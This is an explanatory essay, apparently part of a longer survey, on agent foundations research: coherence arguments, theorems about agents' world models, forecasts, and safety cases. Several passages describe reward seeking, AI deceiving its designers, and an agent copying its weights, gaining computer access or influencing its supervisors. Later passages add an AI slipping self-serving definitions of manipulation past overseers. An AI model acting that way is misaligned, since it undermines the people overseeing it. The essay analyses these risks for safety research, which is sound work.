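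One commenter on Altair's essay objects that elegant mathematics usually describes nothing in the world and that people remember only the exceptions, and points out that researchers could test their theories on people and existing AI models. Another commenter lists ideas that began with pure thought, including Turing machines, Einstein's thought experiments, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The first commenter replies that experiments later separated the successful theories from the failures.

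These positions are compatible if theory comes first and tests follow. Agent foundations has few such tests so far, but the work on whether o3 seeks reward shows they are possible. It started from a theoretical distinction between pursuing a goal and pursuing the signal that measures it, then tested for that difference in a trained model.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define exactly and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is essential to biology, but nobody can write a short equation for it because an animal's fitness depends on its whole body and environment. If rationality resembles fitness, studying ideal agents may reveal little about the messy ones that people build.

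A defender of the realist view offered an analogy with early astronomers. One group assumed that planets follow a simple mathematical rule and guessed circles, while another said nature is too complicated for such rules. The first group was wrong about circles, but its successors found the real laws. Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to describe mathematically, and that people who want to know what makes a start-up succeed learn more from trying things than from writing elegant equations.

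A theory doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Evolutionary theory explains why overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria, even though nobody can calculate the fitness of each bacterium from first principles. Designers might similarly learn from a theory of agency that certain goals give a machine a reason to deceive them.

A long chain of guarantees is harder to build on an approximate theory. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath because addition almost never fails. A tiling argument needs the same reliability, since each agent trusts the next and a small error can matter more with every step. A theory as rough as evolutionary biology could therefore support the warnings about wireheading much better than it could support a proof that a machine's distant successors will be safe.

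Ngo now holds a view close to the one he criticised. Whether agency has an exact theory is still an open question.

### What coherence arguments prove

One reason to expect an exact theory is that irrational agents seem to end up worse off because of their mistakes. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to swap its drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, a trader can swap it to juice, then coffee, then tea again. The agent ends up with the drink it started with and three cents less.

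Arguments like this are called coherence arguments. Their general claim is that an agent will tend to choose strategies worse than some available alternative unless it behaves as though it maximises expected utility. A capable agent would avoid such strategies, so it should look like an expected utility maximiser.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem proves this. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function. It doesn't prove that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything. An agent with gaps in its preferences, like the one in Thornley's shutdown proposal, can avoid needless losses by remembering what it has given up.

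Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "coherence theorem". The tea drinker with circular preferences does lose, and anyone may call the proof of this a coherence theorem. But avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility, and the argument about drinks doesn't establish the stronger condition.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out a different objection, from another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So knowing that a system maximises some utility function doesn't tell us it has a goal in the ordinary sense. A robot that twitches forever, for instance, maximises a function that gives 1 to the history in which it twitches and 0 to every other history. Even the tea drinker could be maximising a function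 that values trading in circles.

According to the comment, Shah's argument is correct but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. That connection is easier to see if utility can depend only on outcomes. Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers a world without chance and an agent that cares about the state of the world at some final time. Suppose the agent can finish with either a red ball or a blue one from each of two starting points, and it chooses red from one and blue from the other. No utility function over the final ball can make both choices strictly better than the alternatives, so maximising utility now rules out some behaviour. This conclusion depends on the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, which needs its own support.

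Training provides some of that support. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments give a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour. If a grader scores a system on its final results, running in circles wastes effort and lowers the score, so training tends to remove this behaviour.

However, training can correct only the losses that occur in it. If nobody offers the agent the third drink, its circular preferences cause no loss and may survive. A gap in its preferences that never leads to a worse result may survive too. Coherence arguments therefore give a reason to expect trained systems to pursue results fairly consistently on tasks like the ones they trained on, but a much weaker reason to expect a single utility function that covers every situation, which the theorems about tiling and self-modification assume.

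### What a competent agent must contain

Another approach infers what an agent must contain from how well it performs. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. But Nayebi (2026) explains in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* that their definition allows trivial models. On a simple task, an agent might succeed by always doing the same thing, without predicting anything.

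Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2025. They showed that an agent must contain a model of how its actions change the world, under these conditions:

- The agent can see the complete state of its environment.
- It never randomises.
- It can pursue any goal in a rich family of tasks with several steps.
- On every one of those goals, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

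An agent's choices between goals can reveal such a model. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and the agent can aim for the door to open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in the next 100 pulls. A competent agent aims for "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large. If it switches when $k$ is about 70, its choices show that a pull opens the door about 70% of the time. Anyone who can set the agent's goals can extract this number without looking inside the agent.

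Real agents make mistakes, sometimes act at random, and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi extended the result to such agents in a 2026 paper, *What Capable Agents Must Know*. He requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of diagnostic tasks. His proof treats each task as a bet on what will happen after a series of actions.

For example, suppose two equally likely histories lead to the same scene. An event has a 90% chance of following the first history and a 10% chance of following the second, and a correct bet on whether it will happen pays 1. An agent that remembers which history occurred wins 0.9 on average. An agent that can't tell them apart wins 0.5 however it bets, an average loss of 0.4 relative to the first agent. If an agent faces many such pairs, it can keep its average loss to 0.04 only if it remembers something about which history occurred in at least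 nine-tenths of them.

The agent needs to preserve only the distinctions that the tasks test. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by comparing it with a set point, and needs no model of the weather or the boiler. Nayebi shows that an agent can succeed at one-step goals like this without a world model. When part of the world is hidden, even a competent agent may be unable to work out the true rules behind what it sees, because different rules can produce the same observations.

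These theorems partly answer Ngo's doubt, since they describe structure that competent agents share however people build them. Nayebi also proves that if two agents solve the same tasks with as little internal structure as possible, there is an exact translation between their internal states. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to search a learned model for the things a goal refers to, but in general the translation can be arbitrarily complicated.

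The shared structure consists mostly of predictions and memory. Agents with opposite goals may need the same knowledge and could pass the same tests of their world models, so the theorems don't show which goal an agent will pursue when it is free to choose. The theorems show that competent agents need accurate beliefs, but not that these agents must have the kind of fixed, explicit utility function used in formal models.

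### Whether the theory could arrive in time

In December 2020, MIRI reported that a set of research directions it had begun in 2017, separate from its work on agent foundations, had largely failed. It later lost confidence that any technical research would succeed soon enough, and in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It parted ways with its agent foundations team later that year, and some of the researchers have continued the work elsewhere.

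Forecasts have since become shorter. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before this update, even the group member with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. A forecast that has changed this much could change again, but agent foundations has progressed much too slowly for any of these dates. Kalai and Lehrer stated the grain of truth condition in 1993. In 2016, Leike and colleagues found a large class of agents that could meet it, and most of a decade later, Wyeth and colleagues proved that such agents converge to equilibrium in repeated games.

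AI could greatly speed up the mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation, along with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In agent foundations, AI models wrote most of the code behind Duclaux and colleagues' results on FairBot and its mirror image.

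Several other problems are precise enough for an AI system to work on directly, so progress on them no longer has to depend on a small group of specialists. One is whether joint AIXI can learn environments with randomness. Another is the question about short consistency proofs whose answer determines how the limited PrudentBot behaves.

The hardest problems haven't yet been stated precisely. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a logical counterfactual, or of the kinds of influence on a patient's wishes that the patient would endorse. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether those assumptions describe a real machine. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1, for example, depends almost entirely on its fairness assumption. An AI system could prove many theorems of this kind without making any machine safer.

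AI systems may also help find better definitions, but people would have to judge these differently from proofs. They can accept a proof from a system they distrust, because a simple program can check each step. If the same system proposes a definition of "manipulation", they have to decide for themselves whether it leaves out something important. A system with the wrong goal could propose a definition that permits actions serving that goal. With AI help, lack of time is therefore a weaker objection to the mathematics than to the choice of what to prove.

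More time would help with both. *My research agenda in agent foundations* expresses the view that one more person would generally do more good by working to slow AI down than by joining the field. Its author works on theory anyway because their own skills are most useful there.

### Theory that helps everyone

A better theory of reasoning could also make AI more capable. For example, an account of how a machine should divide limited computing time among lines of thought would be as useful to developers who ignore safety as to those who don't. Partly because of this risk, MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default.

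This objection is in tension with the claim that the theory is too idealised to matter. If reflective oracles are irrelevant to real machines, publishing theorems about them won't help anyone build those machines. The danger grows as the theory becomes more practical, and it also depends on the result. A proof that some version of utility indifference gives an agent a bad incentive mainly helps people considering that version. A fast replacement for logical induction would be much riskier to publish.

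Developers have also built very capable systems by training large networks, without a theory of ideal agents, so the existing theorems have probably added little to capabilities. That may change if AI systems start to turn abstract results into working programs quickly, because a result that looks harmless today could then become useful much sooner than expected.

### Safety engineers face the same questions

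An alternative to a theory of agency is to borrow methods from industries that already manage dangerous technology. Their engineers write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as organised arguments, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case has to cover only that system and setting, so it doesn't need a theory of all possible machines.

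Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that this method quickly runs into the questions that agent foundations studies. Long, a doctoral student among safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system they are responsible for and its environment. They overlook risks they should have dealt with if the boundary is too small, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too large.

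The boundary of the system that a safety case covers is fairly clear for a lift or a car, but much less clear for an AI agent that can copy its weights, write programs and give instructions to other agents. A boundary around only the original weights leaves out a harmful program that the agent writes, while one around everything the agent might build or persuade someone to do could include much of the world. To draw the boundary sensibly, engineers need to know which later systems will carry on the agent's goal, which is the problem that tiling theorems address.

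Engineers also specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they claim the system is safe. A car's domain might exclude snow, which the car cannot cause. A capable agent can change its own conditions, for instance by gaining access to a new computer or by influencing the people who supervise it. To show that it will stay within its domain, its developers have to predict its choices, including in situations where it has never acted.

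Long's argument shows that safety engineers need answers to these questions, but not that agent foundations will find them. Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by limiting the agent. If it runs on an isolated computer, can't start other programs, and can only suggest changes to a piece of software for people to review, the boundary and the domain are much easier to define. These limits also make the agent much less useful, and the safety case has to cover every permission that developers add to make it more useful.
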